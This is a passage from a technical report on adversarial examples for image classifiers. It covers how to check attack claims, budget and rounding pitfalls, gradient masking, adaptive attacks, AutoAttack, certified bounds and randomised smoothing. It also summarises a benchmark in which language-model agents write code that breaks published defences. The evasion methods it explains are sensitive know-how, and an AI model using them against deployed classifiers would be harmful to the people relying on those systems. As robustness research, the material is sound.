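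| Item in the record | Why a checker needs it |
|---|---|
| Starting input and altered input, as the files the model received | to measure the change and rerun the model |
| True label, and target label if there is one | to tell whether the answer is the intended error |
| Distance rule and budget | to tell whether the change is permitted |
| Units | a change of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 is 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
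| Preprocessing | resizing and rescaling alter the numbers before they reach the network |
| Exact model version | another version may give another answer |
| Random seed | to repeat a search that starts from a random point |
| Query count | to check a claim about the cost of the attack |
| Stopping rule | to know whether the search ended at the first success or after a fixed effort |

A checker can confirm a single successful attack without knowing the seed, query count or stopping rule, but needs all three to repeat the search. These details also matter when an attack fails, because there is no successful input to inspect.

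Carlini and colleagues recommend that researchers release their code, all the attack settings and the exact model they tested. Two of that team had earlier examined a group of published defences, and rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

### The check in order

1. Match each altered input to its starting input, preferably using a copy that the attacker did not supply.
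2. Recompute the distance from the stored files and compare it with the budget.
3. Test that every value is in the valid range.
4. Rerun the fixed model on both inputs. The starting input must be eligible, and the altered one must produce the intended error.
5. Count any violation as a failed attack.

For text and programs, step 2 tests the stated conditions instead, and people may have to judge whether the meaning survived.

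Mądry and colleagues automated much of this checking for two public contests, in which anyone could submit attacks on networks the team had trained. Under the rules in *mnist challenge* (2017), entrants could change each pixel by at most 0.3 and had to keep every value between 0 and 1. They submitted one array of 10,000 rows, each containing the 784 pixel values of an altered test image. *cifar10 challenge* describes the companion contest for colour images, where an attack also had to be valid to appear on the leaderboard.

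The checking program for the colour pictures, *run_attack.py*, tests the array's shape and range. It then loads its own copy of the test set and finds the largest difference between any submitted value and its original. If that difference exceeds the limit, the program prints both numbers and stops without scoring the file. A single value over the limit, out of roughly 31 million, therefore disqualifies an entry.

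That is reasonable in a contest, where the entrant can fix the file and send it again. In an experiment, marking only the offending images as failures is more informative. Suppose an attack makes a model err on 500 of 1,000 eligible images, but 100 of the 500 altered images exceed the limit. Counting those 100 as failures gives a success rate of 400/1,000, or 40%. Ignoring the violations gives 50%, and dropping the 100 images from the test gives 400/900, or 44%. Clipping the offending images back to the limit makes them valid, but the checker then has to rerun the model, because clipping after the search often makes the attack fail.

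Even a few violations can change a ranking. The three best white-box entries in the MNIST contest reduced the model's accuracy to 88.00%, 88.04% and 88.06%, so six images out of 10,000 separated first place from third.

Even a simple distance test can go wrong. A file may contain NaN ("not a number"), and a test of whether NaN is greater than a limit always returns "false". Since *run_attack.py* stops only if the largest change is greater than the limit, an array containing NaN would pass both its distance test and its range test. A program that accepted a file only if the largest change was at or below the limit would reject it. Errors can also arise if a program subtracts one 8-bit image from another without first converting the numbers to a wider format. Negative results then wrap around, so 3 minus 253 gives 6 instead of -250, and a change of 250 looks like a change of 6.

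### Numerical tolerance

Computers store most fractions only approximately, so when an attack changes a value by exactly the limit, the difference a checker calculates can be very slightly over it. *run_attack.py* allows an extra 0.0001 on a scale of 0 to 255. This tolerance is several times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers at the top of the scale, but only a ten-thousandth of one pixel step.

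A tolerance should be larger than the rounding error but much smaller than one step in pixel value, so that it doesn't effectively raise the limit. For 8-bit files, a checker can avoid rounding error by measuring changes in whole steps, since computers subtract whole numbers exactly.

### Budgets in the wrong units

Many networks take rescaled inputs. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) gives examples that include scales of 0 to 1, −1 to 1 and −3 to 3, and some networks rescale each colour by its own mean and standard deviation. The same numerical budget therefore allows a different amount of change to the original image on each scale.

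Suppose the preprocessing subtracts 0.5 from each pixel value and then divides by 0.25. The subtraction cancels out when a checker compares two images, but the division makes every change four times larger. If the attacker applies a budget of 8/255 to the rescaled data, the real limit in pixel units is

0.25 × 8/255 = 2/255.

The attack is then much weaker than its stated limit implies, and the model looks more robust than it is. The attacker would need a limit of 32/255 on the rescaled data to allow changes of 8/255 in pixel units.

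The distance check doesn't catch this fault, because a change of 2/255 is within a budget of 8/255. Recording the size of each change as well as the budget can reveal it. L∞ attacks usually change at least some values by the full budget, so if no value in 1,000 altered images moved by more than 2/255, the units are probably wrong. Shirian and colleagues recorded both sizes and budgets for their L1 attacks, and defined all their limits on the original scale of 0 to 1.

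This preprocessing also changes the valid range to between −2 and 2. A program that still clips values to between 0 and 1 would turn every black pixel mid-grey. The distance check would catch this error, because the change is half the full range.

Rounding the budget causes a subtler error. Some researchers write 8/255 as 0.031, which is only about 7.9/255. This makes the limit about 1% tighter for a search over unrounded pixel values. The effect is larger for 8-bit images, whose pixel values can change only in whole steps of 1/255. Eight steps would exceed 0.031, so each value can change by at most seven, an eighth less than intended.

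Saving the file can also break this limit. If an attack moves a value by the full 7.9 steps and the attacker then rounds it to the nearest whole number, the saved value has moved by eight steps, which exceeds the limit by 0.0004 on a scale of 0 to 1. A check would detect this violation with a tolerance of 0.0001 but miss it with a tolerance of 0.001.

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 7 of the 99 entries have a note saying they use a limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255, which is larger by about a tenth of a pixel step (1/255). One of them has a robust accuracy of 52.86% and ranks just above an entry without the note at 52.84%. The higher-ranked model's accuracy falls by about 35 percentage points as the limit rises from zero to 0.031. If the loss is roughly steady, raising the limit to 8/255 would lower its accuracy by about another 0.4 points and reverse the order. The ranking isn't adjusted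 for this difference, though the notes let readers account for it.

### Attacks that must survive as image files

A change of 0.4/255 disappears when the attacker saves the image as an 8-bit file, because a pixel value that went from 120 to 120.4 during the attack is rounded back to 120. If no value changed by more than this, the saved image is identical to the original. The attack may have worked on the unrounded values, but the attacker has no altered image to send.

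Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, reviewed 25 papers on adversarial examples from major computer-vision conferences. In 22 of them, the attacks produced arrays of unrounded numbers rather than images. Two of the three exceptions were physical attacks, where the researchers had to print their patterns or show them on a screen.

A report on a 2017 attack competition defended giving attackers direct access to the unrounded inputs, because an attacker might upload a PNG file designed to be read incorrectly. Bonnet and colleagues reply that such a file attacks the software that loads the image, not the classifier. They ask why an attacker who could inject any number would keep to values between 0 and 1. In their view, a white-box attacker can feed unrounded numbers to a private copy of the network but must give the real system an image. They add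 that a defender could block most published attacks just by checking for whole pixel values.

The objection to unrounded inputs seems right for attacks on a service that accepts image files. It is weaker against research that treats the network as a mathematical function, where unrounded inputs are legitimate if the researchers say they used them.

Bonnet and colleagues also worked out how rounding changes the size of a perturbation. Suppose the fast gradient sign method moves every value by ε pixel steps. If ε is below 0.5, rounding cancels the attack. If ε is between 0.5 and 1, rounding increases every change to a full step, so a change of 0.6 grows by two thirds and exceeds its limit.

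For a perturbation of L2 length ρ in a random direction over n values, rounding shortens the perturbation on average when ρ²/n is below about 0.08. That corresponds to a typical change of 0.28 steps per value. When the changes are much larger, the expected squared length rises from ρ² to

ρ² + n/12,

because the rounding errors are then spread evenly between −½ and ½, and the average square of such an error is 1/12.

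*Walking on the Edge* (2019) compares attacks with and without the requirement that pixel values be whole numbers. Rounding made almost no difference to attacks that changed the image a lot. It caused more failures for the L2 version of PGD and for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which can end so close to the decision boundary that rounding moves the image back to the correct side.

An attacker can avoid much of this loss by choosing whether to round each value up or down. Suppose a linear score must fall by 1 to change the answer. Lowering one pixel value by a step reduces the score by 3, and lowering another by a step reduces it by 1. An attack lowers both values by 0.4 steps, which reduces the score by 1.6 and succeeds. Ordinary rounding restores both values, so the attack fails. Rounding the first value down and the second up lowers only the first, by a whole step, which reduces the score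 by 3, so the attack succeeds again. But the largest change is now 1 step instead of 0.4, so the distance check has to come after the rounding.

A real image has far too many combinations to try. In their second paper, Bonnet and colleagues look for whole-number changes ℓ that minimise

D(ℓ) + λ · L(ℓ),

where D is the cost of the changes, L is below zero when the image still fools the model, and λ sets the balance between them. D measures how easily a detector could notice each change, though the same method works with plain distance. They treat L as linear near the attacked image, which lets the program choose each value separately. A binary search then looks for the smallest λ that works, and the program tests each candidate on the real network. DDN, one of the leading L2 attacks, avoids the extra stage because it can round at every step of its search.

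### Confirming that the model is the same

The check also requires the model that the attacker fooled. For the first few months of the *mnist challenge*, the organisers kept the network's weights and training seed secret, so entrants could not tell whether the network had stayed the same. To address this, the organisers published the SHA-256 digest of the model file, a 64-character string computed from the file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file would almost certainly change the digest. After the organisers released the network in October 2017, anyone could compute its digest and compare it with the published one.

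A matching digest shows that the released file is the one the organisers committed to, but not that they used it for scoring. Entrants could check the scoring by running their own submission on the released network and comparing its predictions with those the organisers had sent them for every submitted image.

A digest of the weights doesn't cover the rest of the system. Different preprocessing code, software libraries or processors can shift the scores slightly, which may change the answer for an input that barely crosses the decision boundary.

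If a model's answer depends on earlier queries or on chance, the same input can produce an error once and a correct answer the next time. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018) therefore required each classifier to be deterministic, keep no memory and process one image at a time. Attackers could make up to 1,000 queries per image. In the attack contest, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* (2018), the organisers fixed the five target models for two weeks at a time. They scored attacks by the median L2 distance and gave a failed attack the distance from the starting image to a plain grey one, so that attackers could not improve their median by leaving out hard images.

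A hosted model is harder to check because its provider can update it without telling anyone. An adversarial example is defined for one fixed function f, but after an update the checker may be testing a different function from the one the attacker searched against. Suppose an attacker reports that on Monday a service labeled a starting image "cat" and the altered image "dog". If the service labels the altered image "cat" on Friday, the checker can't tell whether an update stopped the attack from working or the report was wrong. If the service still labels it "dog", the checker must also resend the starting image, because an updated model might label that "dog" too.

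An update during a search is worse, because a query attack keeps a change to the image if the score improves, and the improvement may come from the new model. A careful attacker therefore saves every reply with its date and any version name the provider supplies, and resends a few unaltered images throughout the search. If their scores change on a deterministic service, something in the service has changed. If they stay the same, the model is probably the same, although an update could leave those images unaffected. Once the provider withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can rerun it, so the saved replies are the best evidence left, and others have to trust that they are genuine.

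### The DEEPSEC critique

Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC in 2019 as a platform for comparing attacks and defences under uniform conditions. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) argued that readers should disregard its main results except as evidence about how attacks transfer between models. Many of his objections concern perturbation budgets, denominators and model versions.

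Some of the limits were too large. On CIFAR-10, Ling and colleagues used L∞ limits of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual 8/255. Other tests used limits as high as 0.6, which let an attacker change any pixel to any value between 0.4 and 0.6. The attacker can then replace a picture with a low-contrast version of a different one. A larger limit should never lower the success rate, but on MNIST the reported rate was lower at 0.6 than at 0.2.

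The success rates also had different denominators. One comparison was between LLC, a single-step attack aimed at the least likely class, and ILLC, its iterative version. Against an adversarially trained model, LLC had a success rate of 39% and ILLC 16.3%, so the weaker attack looked better. But the platform tested only the altered images that had already fooled an undefended model. There were 134 of these for LLC and 1,000 for ILLC, so LLC succeeded about 52 times and ILLC 163 times. Carlini calls the two percentages incomparable, and the counts suggest that ILLC should have ranked above LLC.

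Readers could find these faults in the published tables. Others came to light only when Carlini ran code or compared the results with earlier work:

| Attack on MNIST | Success in DEEPSEC | Success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 30.4% | 66%, Carlini's version on DEEPSEC's model |
| JSMA, which changes few pixels | 76% | 95%, official version |
| Iterative gradient sign | 75.6% | 100%, earlier work |
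| PGD | 82.4% | 100%, earlier work |

Carlini also ran DEEPSEC's fast gradient sign code 16 times. The success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The 66% from his own version is almost five standard deviations above that average, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The spread is also a problem, because two single runs could easily differ by 15 points even if the attacks were equally effective. The basic fast gradient sign method makes no random choices, so the variation presumably came from another part of the test, such as the selection of images. Recording the seeds and the selected images would help find the source.

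The name of a defence can also be misleading. DEEPSEC's "PGD adversarial training" was supposed to reproduce the method of Mądry and colleagues. Carlini says that Ling and colleagues used a smaller network, mixed unaltered images into the training and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. They concluded that a weaker form of adversarial training worked better, which contradicted earlier results. They also tested this defence against L0 and L1 attacks, although its designers had claimed robustness only to L∞ changes. Carlini says investigators should state when they test a defence beyond the limits its designers claimed.

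DEEPSEC averaged results over different kinds of limit. One average gave L∞ attacks a weight of 50%, L2 attacks 45% and L0 attacks 5%. The result would describe an attacker who chose a limit and then an attack at random, whereas a real attacker would use whichever permitted attack worked best against the defence. Ling and colleagues had also crafted the attacks on undefended models and then ran them against the defended ones, so even the best figure in each row measured only how well an attack transferred.

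## What a failed attack shows, and what a proof shows

One valid adversarial example proves that the model is not robust at the starting input. A failed attack does not prove that the model is robust there, because robustness is a claim about every input in the allowed set S(x), and an attack tries only a few of them. The attack may have failed because S(x) contains no adversarial example, because the search was too weak to find one, or because the program had a bug.

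Nobody can test every permitted version of a picture. At a budget of 8/255, most values in an 8-bit picture can take 17 levels, so a CIFAR-10 picture has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Random sampling doesn't help much when errors are rare. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

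A failed attack is stronger evidence that no adversarial example exists when the search usually finds those that do. Suppose half the images in a test have an adversarial example within the stated limits, and the search fails on one image. If the search succeeds on 90% of the images that have one, the chance that this image has one is still about 9%. If it succeeds on only 20%, the chance is about 44%, not much lower than the 50% before the search. For a new defence, nobody knows which of these success rates is closer to the real one.

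Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and adding another attack can only lower it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, the guide to the public benchmark of robust models, show this on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model gets 46 right before any attack. PGD leaves 29 right answers, or 58%. APGD, the version of PGD that adapts its step size, leaves 27, and a second run with a different loss leaves 26, or 52%. (The same model keeps 59.53% on the benchmark's full test, which uses stronger attacks, so the choice of 50 images mattered more here than the choice of attack.)

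### Masked gradients

A search that follows the gradient can fail because the gradient is useless, even if adversarial examples are plentiful. Researchers call this gradient masking.

The four-value linear classifier from the section on white-box attacks outputs "yes" at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and "no" at (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6). Suppose a defender adds a step that rounds every input value to the nearest tenth before the classifier computes its score. A tiny change to the input now leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point. But the classifier still outputs "no" at (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6), so the defence has stopped PGD from finding this adversarial example without removing it.

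An attacker who knows about the rounding can run the real model forwards but compute the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. In the example, it recovers the gradient (2, −1, 3, −2), and a single step of 0.1 then finds the adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues mention two other ways around masking, which are to query the model as a black-box attacker would or to use a different loss, such as the logit-based loss that defeated defensive distillation.

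Masking often happens by accident. If a model adds random noise to its input, its gradient changes each time, so the attack partly follows the noise. If a model first "cleans" the input through many rounds of optimisation, its gradient is slow to compute and often very large or close to zero. Croce and colleagues therefore normally admit a model to their benchmark only if its gradients are generally not zero, its answers involve no randomness, and it runs no optimisation loop when it classifies. They say that defences that fail these conditions often only make gradient-based attacks harder, but they make an exception for defences with a concrete proof.

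Some test results are warning signs because a working search should not produce them:

- A single step does better than many steps. The longer search has the same allowed set and more chances to correct its course.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. An attacker who has the whole model can run the black-box attack too, so the white-box search must be missing something.
- Random changes cause errors on images where the gradient attack found none.

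Two more signs of masking are an attack success rate that falls as the budget grows, and one that stays below 100% even when the budget is unlimited. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues showed signs of masking under an L2 limit, where random search with squares left far fewer right answers than PGD did. They had trained the network adversarially and had not set out to hide anything, so masking can occur unintentionally.

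### Adaptive attacks

A defence may be weak even when there are no warning signs, because a standard attack can also fail for reasons peculiar to that defence. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers have tuned all existing attacks and their default settings against existing defences, so these attacks have a good chance of working badly on a new one. An adaptive attack is designed for a specific defence. Its designer asks why the defence might stop existing attacks, then changes the loss, the gradient or the search to remove that obstacle.

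Two attacks described earlier work this way. Carlini and Wagner merged a classifier and its detector into one function and attacked both together. Athalye and colleagues averaged over random viewing conditions to make their printed turtle, and the same method works against a defence that randomly blurs or shifts its input. By contrast, Xu and colleagues measured their detector's high catch rates against attacks that were not designed to evade it. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to such attacks a bare minimum, and say that testing only against them is of very limited use.

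An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which says that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a small key is public. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep part of a defence secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't work it out from queries. This allows fresh random noise for every input, but not a fixed random vector added to every output, because the attacker can find that vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

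Defences have a poor record under adaptive attack. In a March 2025 draft of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. Athalye and colleagues attacked eight in one paper in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen in 2020. The designers of several defences broken in 2020 had already tested them with adaptive attacks, but they presumably hoped the attacks would fail, which put them in a bad position to run the tests. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to change their mindset completely once the defence is finished and try as hard as they can to break it.

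### AutoAttack and what it misses

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two teams may design quite different ones for the same defence. AutoAttack is a standard substitute that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks and counts the model as wrong on an image if any of them succeeds:

1. APGD with the usual loss
2. APGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn, with a loss based on logits
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary
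4. Square Attack, the random search that needs only scores

The loss in the second attack divides the correct class's lead over its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, this ratio is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the ratio is still 0.5, so the scaling that defensive distillation relies on has no effect. Square Attack is included for models with masked gradients.

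In a large comparison, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for almost every defence. It is still a fixed set of attacks, though, and a new defence can happen to resist it. RobustBench therefore lists a "best known" robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure, and three CIFAR-10 entries show why. Each one adds a component to an existing robust model or builds on one:

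| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | The model it builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading model | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on an older model | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

Under AutoAttack alone, all three look like improvements, by between 1 and 5 percentage points. Under a better attack, all three are less robust than the models they started from. The better attack on MeanSparse was APGD with BPDA. For the neural ODE, it was enough to add adversarial examples transferred from the original model. The MeanSparse result in the first row matters most, because MeanSparse would top the leaderboard without the adaptive attack.

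The gap can be much larger. An entry called k-winners-take-all kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 7.40% after one more run of APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack. So an AutoAttack figure is probably close to the true robust accuracy for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but there is good reason to doubt it for a model with an unusual component.

### When the attack code is at fault

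An attack can also fail because of its code or default settings. In AttackBench, whose ranking of white-box attacks appears earlier in this report, Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations and found large differences between versions of the same attack. They used nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

Their optimality score compares areas under the curve of robust accuracy against budget. Let A be the area for one attack, A* the area for the best result that any tested attack achieved on each image, and B the area if no attack ever succeeded. The score on one network is

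(B − A) / (B − A*),

and they average it over the networks. If A* is half of B and A is 60% of B, the score is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. Even a score of 100% would not rule out smaller adversarial examples that all the tested attacks missed.

For APGD, the score depended heavily on who had written the code:

| Test | Code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 | original | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, L1 | ART library | 26% |
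| ImageNet, L∞ | AdvLib library | 97% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | original | 39.1% |

The original code did much better than ART in the first comparison but much worse than AdvLib in the second, so "use the official version" is not a safe rule. In the first comparison, ART started the search from five random points, its default, while the original started from one. The extra starts used up the 2,000 passes that the benchmark allows per image before the search could reach small budgets, so the 26% is partly a result of that cap. Someone testing a single budget with plenty of computing time would probably benefit from the five starts. The ImageNet gap seems to come from the loss, since the original used the standard one and AdvLib used the logit ratio described above.

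Other faults were bugs. One library's version of DeepFool crashed on certain labels, and the original code for the BB attack crashed unless its starting points fooled the model on every image. One library's version of BB succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under L1, even with no limit on the size of the change. Many libraries also return the last image the search visited instead of the best one, which can make a successful attack look like a failure.

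### Letting language models break defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can design adaptive attacks in place of scarce experts. It uses agents, meaning language models that can write and run code on their own. An agent receives a description of a defence and its code, and has to produce images that fool the defence.

The benchmark consists of exercises from a self-study course, which implement known defences in easy-to-read code, and researchers' own code for published defences. In the final version, presented at the ICML conference in July 2025, the strongest group of agents together broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the defences in researchers' own code.

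| Model behind the agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |

The two models did nearly equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. Performance on tidy exercises was therefore a poor guide to how well an agent could attack real code. Both models are now old, and current agents would very likely do better.

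The failed attacks on the other 63% of the defences are weak evidence that those defences are robust, because experts in 2025 could easily outperform the agents, and published attacks had already broken some of the defences. The 37% success rate also needs careful interpretation, because the team sometimes ran a simplified version of a defence or chose settings that may not suit it. The team says that a break in the benchmark is not conclusive evidence against the method.

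In the March draft, Carlini and colleagues report narrowing 612,495 papers to 211 distinct defences with public code. They could run the code from only 46 of the papers, and the rest failed mostly because of outdated software or missing instructions. They don't suggest that the other defences were wrong. But nobody can refute a defence that nobody can run, so the absence of a successful attack on it means very little.

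### Adversarial training and the best current results

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs. It looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

For each batch of training images, the program runs an attack such as PGD against the current model, computes the loss on the altered images with their correct labels, and adjusts the parameters to lower that loss. The model changes after every batch, so the program has to run the attack again each time. With ten attack steps, training takes roughly ten times as much computation as usual. The procedure does not prove that the finished model is robust, because the attack can miss the worst change during training just as it can during testing.

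Much of the recent progress has come from more data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same network on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 pictures and pictures from an image generator. Going from no generated pictures to 90% raised the network's accuracy against 40 steps of PGD from 56.9% to 73.8%, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 77% to 94%.

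The best models in Croce and colleagues' list of downloadable models were, as of 22 May 2026:

| Test set | Limit | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Right answers lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 24% |

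Ordinary networks score 0.00% in all the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests here. The model of Mądry and colleagues, published in 2018, scores 44.04% in the first test, and the record has since risen by about 30 percentage points. The first row shows the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which was also first on the website's leaderboard on 2 April 2026. Some of its remaining errors are on images that people can't label either.

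The ImageNet limit is half the CIFAR-10 limit, so the 59.68% is not directly comparable with the 73.71%. The top two ImageNet models are only 0.12 points apart, or six of the 5,000 images.

Wu and colleagues report a higher figure for CIFAR-10, 74.97% under AutoAttack. Their model is a large vision transformer, a type of network that had previously done worse than others on small data sets. Their paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, but the model was not on the April 2026 leaderboard. They measured the figure themselves, and it's plausible because they used the standard attack on what looks like an ordinary adversarially trained network.

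### Proving robustness with bounds

A certificate avoids the weakness of failed attacks by covering the whole allowed set at once. A certificate is easy to compute for the linear classifier. Its score at the starting input is 0.6, and changes within a budget of 0.05 can lower it by at most 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.4. The score stays at 0.2 or above, so no permitted change can turn "yes" into "no".

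Bound propagation extends the idea to neural networks:

1. Write each input value as an interval, from x − ε to x + ε.
2. For every unit in the next layer, compute the lowest and highest values it could take, given those intervals.
3. Continue layer by layer to the logits.
4. If the correct class's lowest possible logit is above every other class's highest, the answer can't change.

The bounds are valid but often too wide. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden units that both compute max(0, x). Its score is the first unit minus the second, plus 0.1, and it answers "yes" if the score is positive. The two units always cancel, so the score is always 0.1 and no change to x can alter the answer. If x is 0.5 and the budget is 0.1, each unit lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but the method treats them as if they could vary separately. Its lower bound on the score is therefore 0.4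 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the proof fails even though the model is robust.

A failed proof, like a failed attack, leaves open whether an altered input within the stated limits can make the model err. Methods that give tighter bounds track how the units depend on the same inputs, but they need more computation. Another approach is to train the network so that simple methods give narrow bounds, but this usually makes the network less accurate.

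An attack gives an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, and a proof gives a lower limit. RobustBench includes one CIFAR-10 model with a proof, published in 2020. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the model is 32.64% accurate under AutoAttack, and the proof guarantees at least 32.24%. The two figures differ by 40 images out of 10,000, and the true value lies between them. The leading model has an upper limit of 73.71% but no listed proof of a lower limit.

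This precision comes with a large loss of accuracy on unaltered images, of which the certified model classifies only 44.73% correctly. Its certified accuracy of 32.24% is also not the highest among certified models today. The benchmark mainly collects defences without proofs, and Croce and colleagues refer readers interested in certificates elsewhere. Still, the practical choice is between a model with proven resistance on fewer images and the leading model, which almost certainly resists attack on far more images but has no proof.

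### Randomised smoothing

Bounds become harder to keep tight as networks grow. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. It builds a new classifier g from the original classifier f. To classify an input x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in x, runs f on the result, and repeats this many times. It then returns the label that f outputs most often.

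Suppose that under this noise, f gives the top class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every change with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so

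R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The guarantee holds because moving the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap a great deal. A shift of size r moves the cloud by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the top class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). At a shift of 0.32, the top class still has at least 74% and the runner-up at most 26%. At 0.64, both could reach 50%, so the guarantee ends. The argument does not depend on what is inside f.

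More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but f then has to classify noisier images. With σ = 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, an ordinary network would usually do badly, so f has to be trained on noisy images as well.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a real network, so the program estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower limit. Suppose it allows a 0.1% risk of error and takes 1 − p_A as the upper limit for the runner-up. If all of 100 noisy copies get the same label, p_A is at least 0.933 and the radius is 0.75. If all of 100,000 copies do, the radius is 1.9. A large radius therefore requires a great many runs of the network for each image. Unlike a proof from bound propagation, this one has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

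### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate holds for one measure of distance. An L2 radius of 0.64 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees resistance to L∞ changes only up to 0.64/√3072, or about 2.9/255. Covering 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74, which at σ = 0.5 means the model must predict the top class on 99.975% of noisy copies. On a 299 × 299 colour image, a radius of 0.64 covers L∞ changes of only about 0.3/255.

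Changes such as rotation or fog can be far outside any of these limits. A model trained to be robust inside a limit may even do worse than an ordinary one outside it. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network got 74.4% right, and three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. They add that adversarial training does help on average across all the kinds of corruption in that collection. None of these models was certified, but a certificate would not have covered the fog either.

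Proving that the answer stays the same also doesn't prove that it is right. If a model labels a cat "dog", a certificate for that picture proves that small changes won't correct the mistake. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only inputs that the model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It still assumes that the original label fits every input in the allowed set. That was false for the certified digit model, which gave the same answers even after the images had changed enough for people to give different ones.

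Each certificate covers one input and the permitted alterations of it. A certified accuracy of 32.24% is an average over a test set and doesn't guarantee anything about a particular new picture. The program can compute a certificate for the new picture too, but without a label, the certificate can guarantee only that no permitted alteration changes the model's answer, not that the answer is correct. If the new pictures come from a different camera or show unfamiliar objects, the model may be wrong on most of them, and the program may certify a smaller share.

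## Why adversarial examples exist

Within the usual limits on alterations, a strong attack can make an ordinary network misclassify almost every picture, even if the network classifies more than 90% of unaltered pictures correctly. Researchers have attributed this to the way networks compute scores, to patterns in the data, to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and to a shortage of training data. Only some of these explanations also account for why an attack made for one model can also work on another.

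### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist mainly because networks respond almost linearly to small changes and their inputs have a great many values. They attributed the near-linearity to designers choosing components that are easy to train. Earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. If the weights have average size m and each of n input values may change by ε, the score can move by εmn. This effect grows with n even though ε stays fixed, so a model with enough input values can be very sensitive to changes that nobody would notice.

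Suppose a linear model has 10,000 weights, each +1 or −1, and each input value may change by 0.01. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.01 = 1.

The fast gradient sign method supports this account because it treats the network as linear and still fools deep networks in one step. Training on random noise did little to protect against the attack. On handwritten digits, networks trained with two kinds of random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked images, about as many as an ordinary network, while one trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%.

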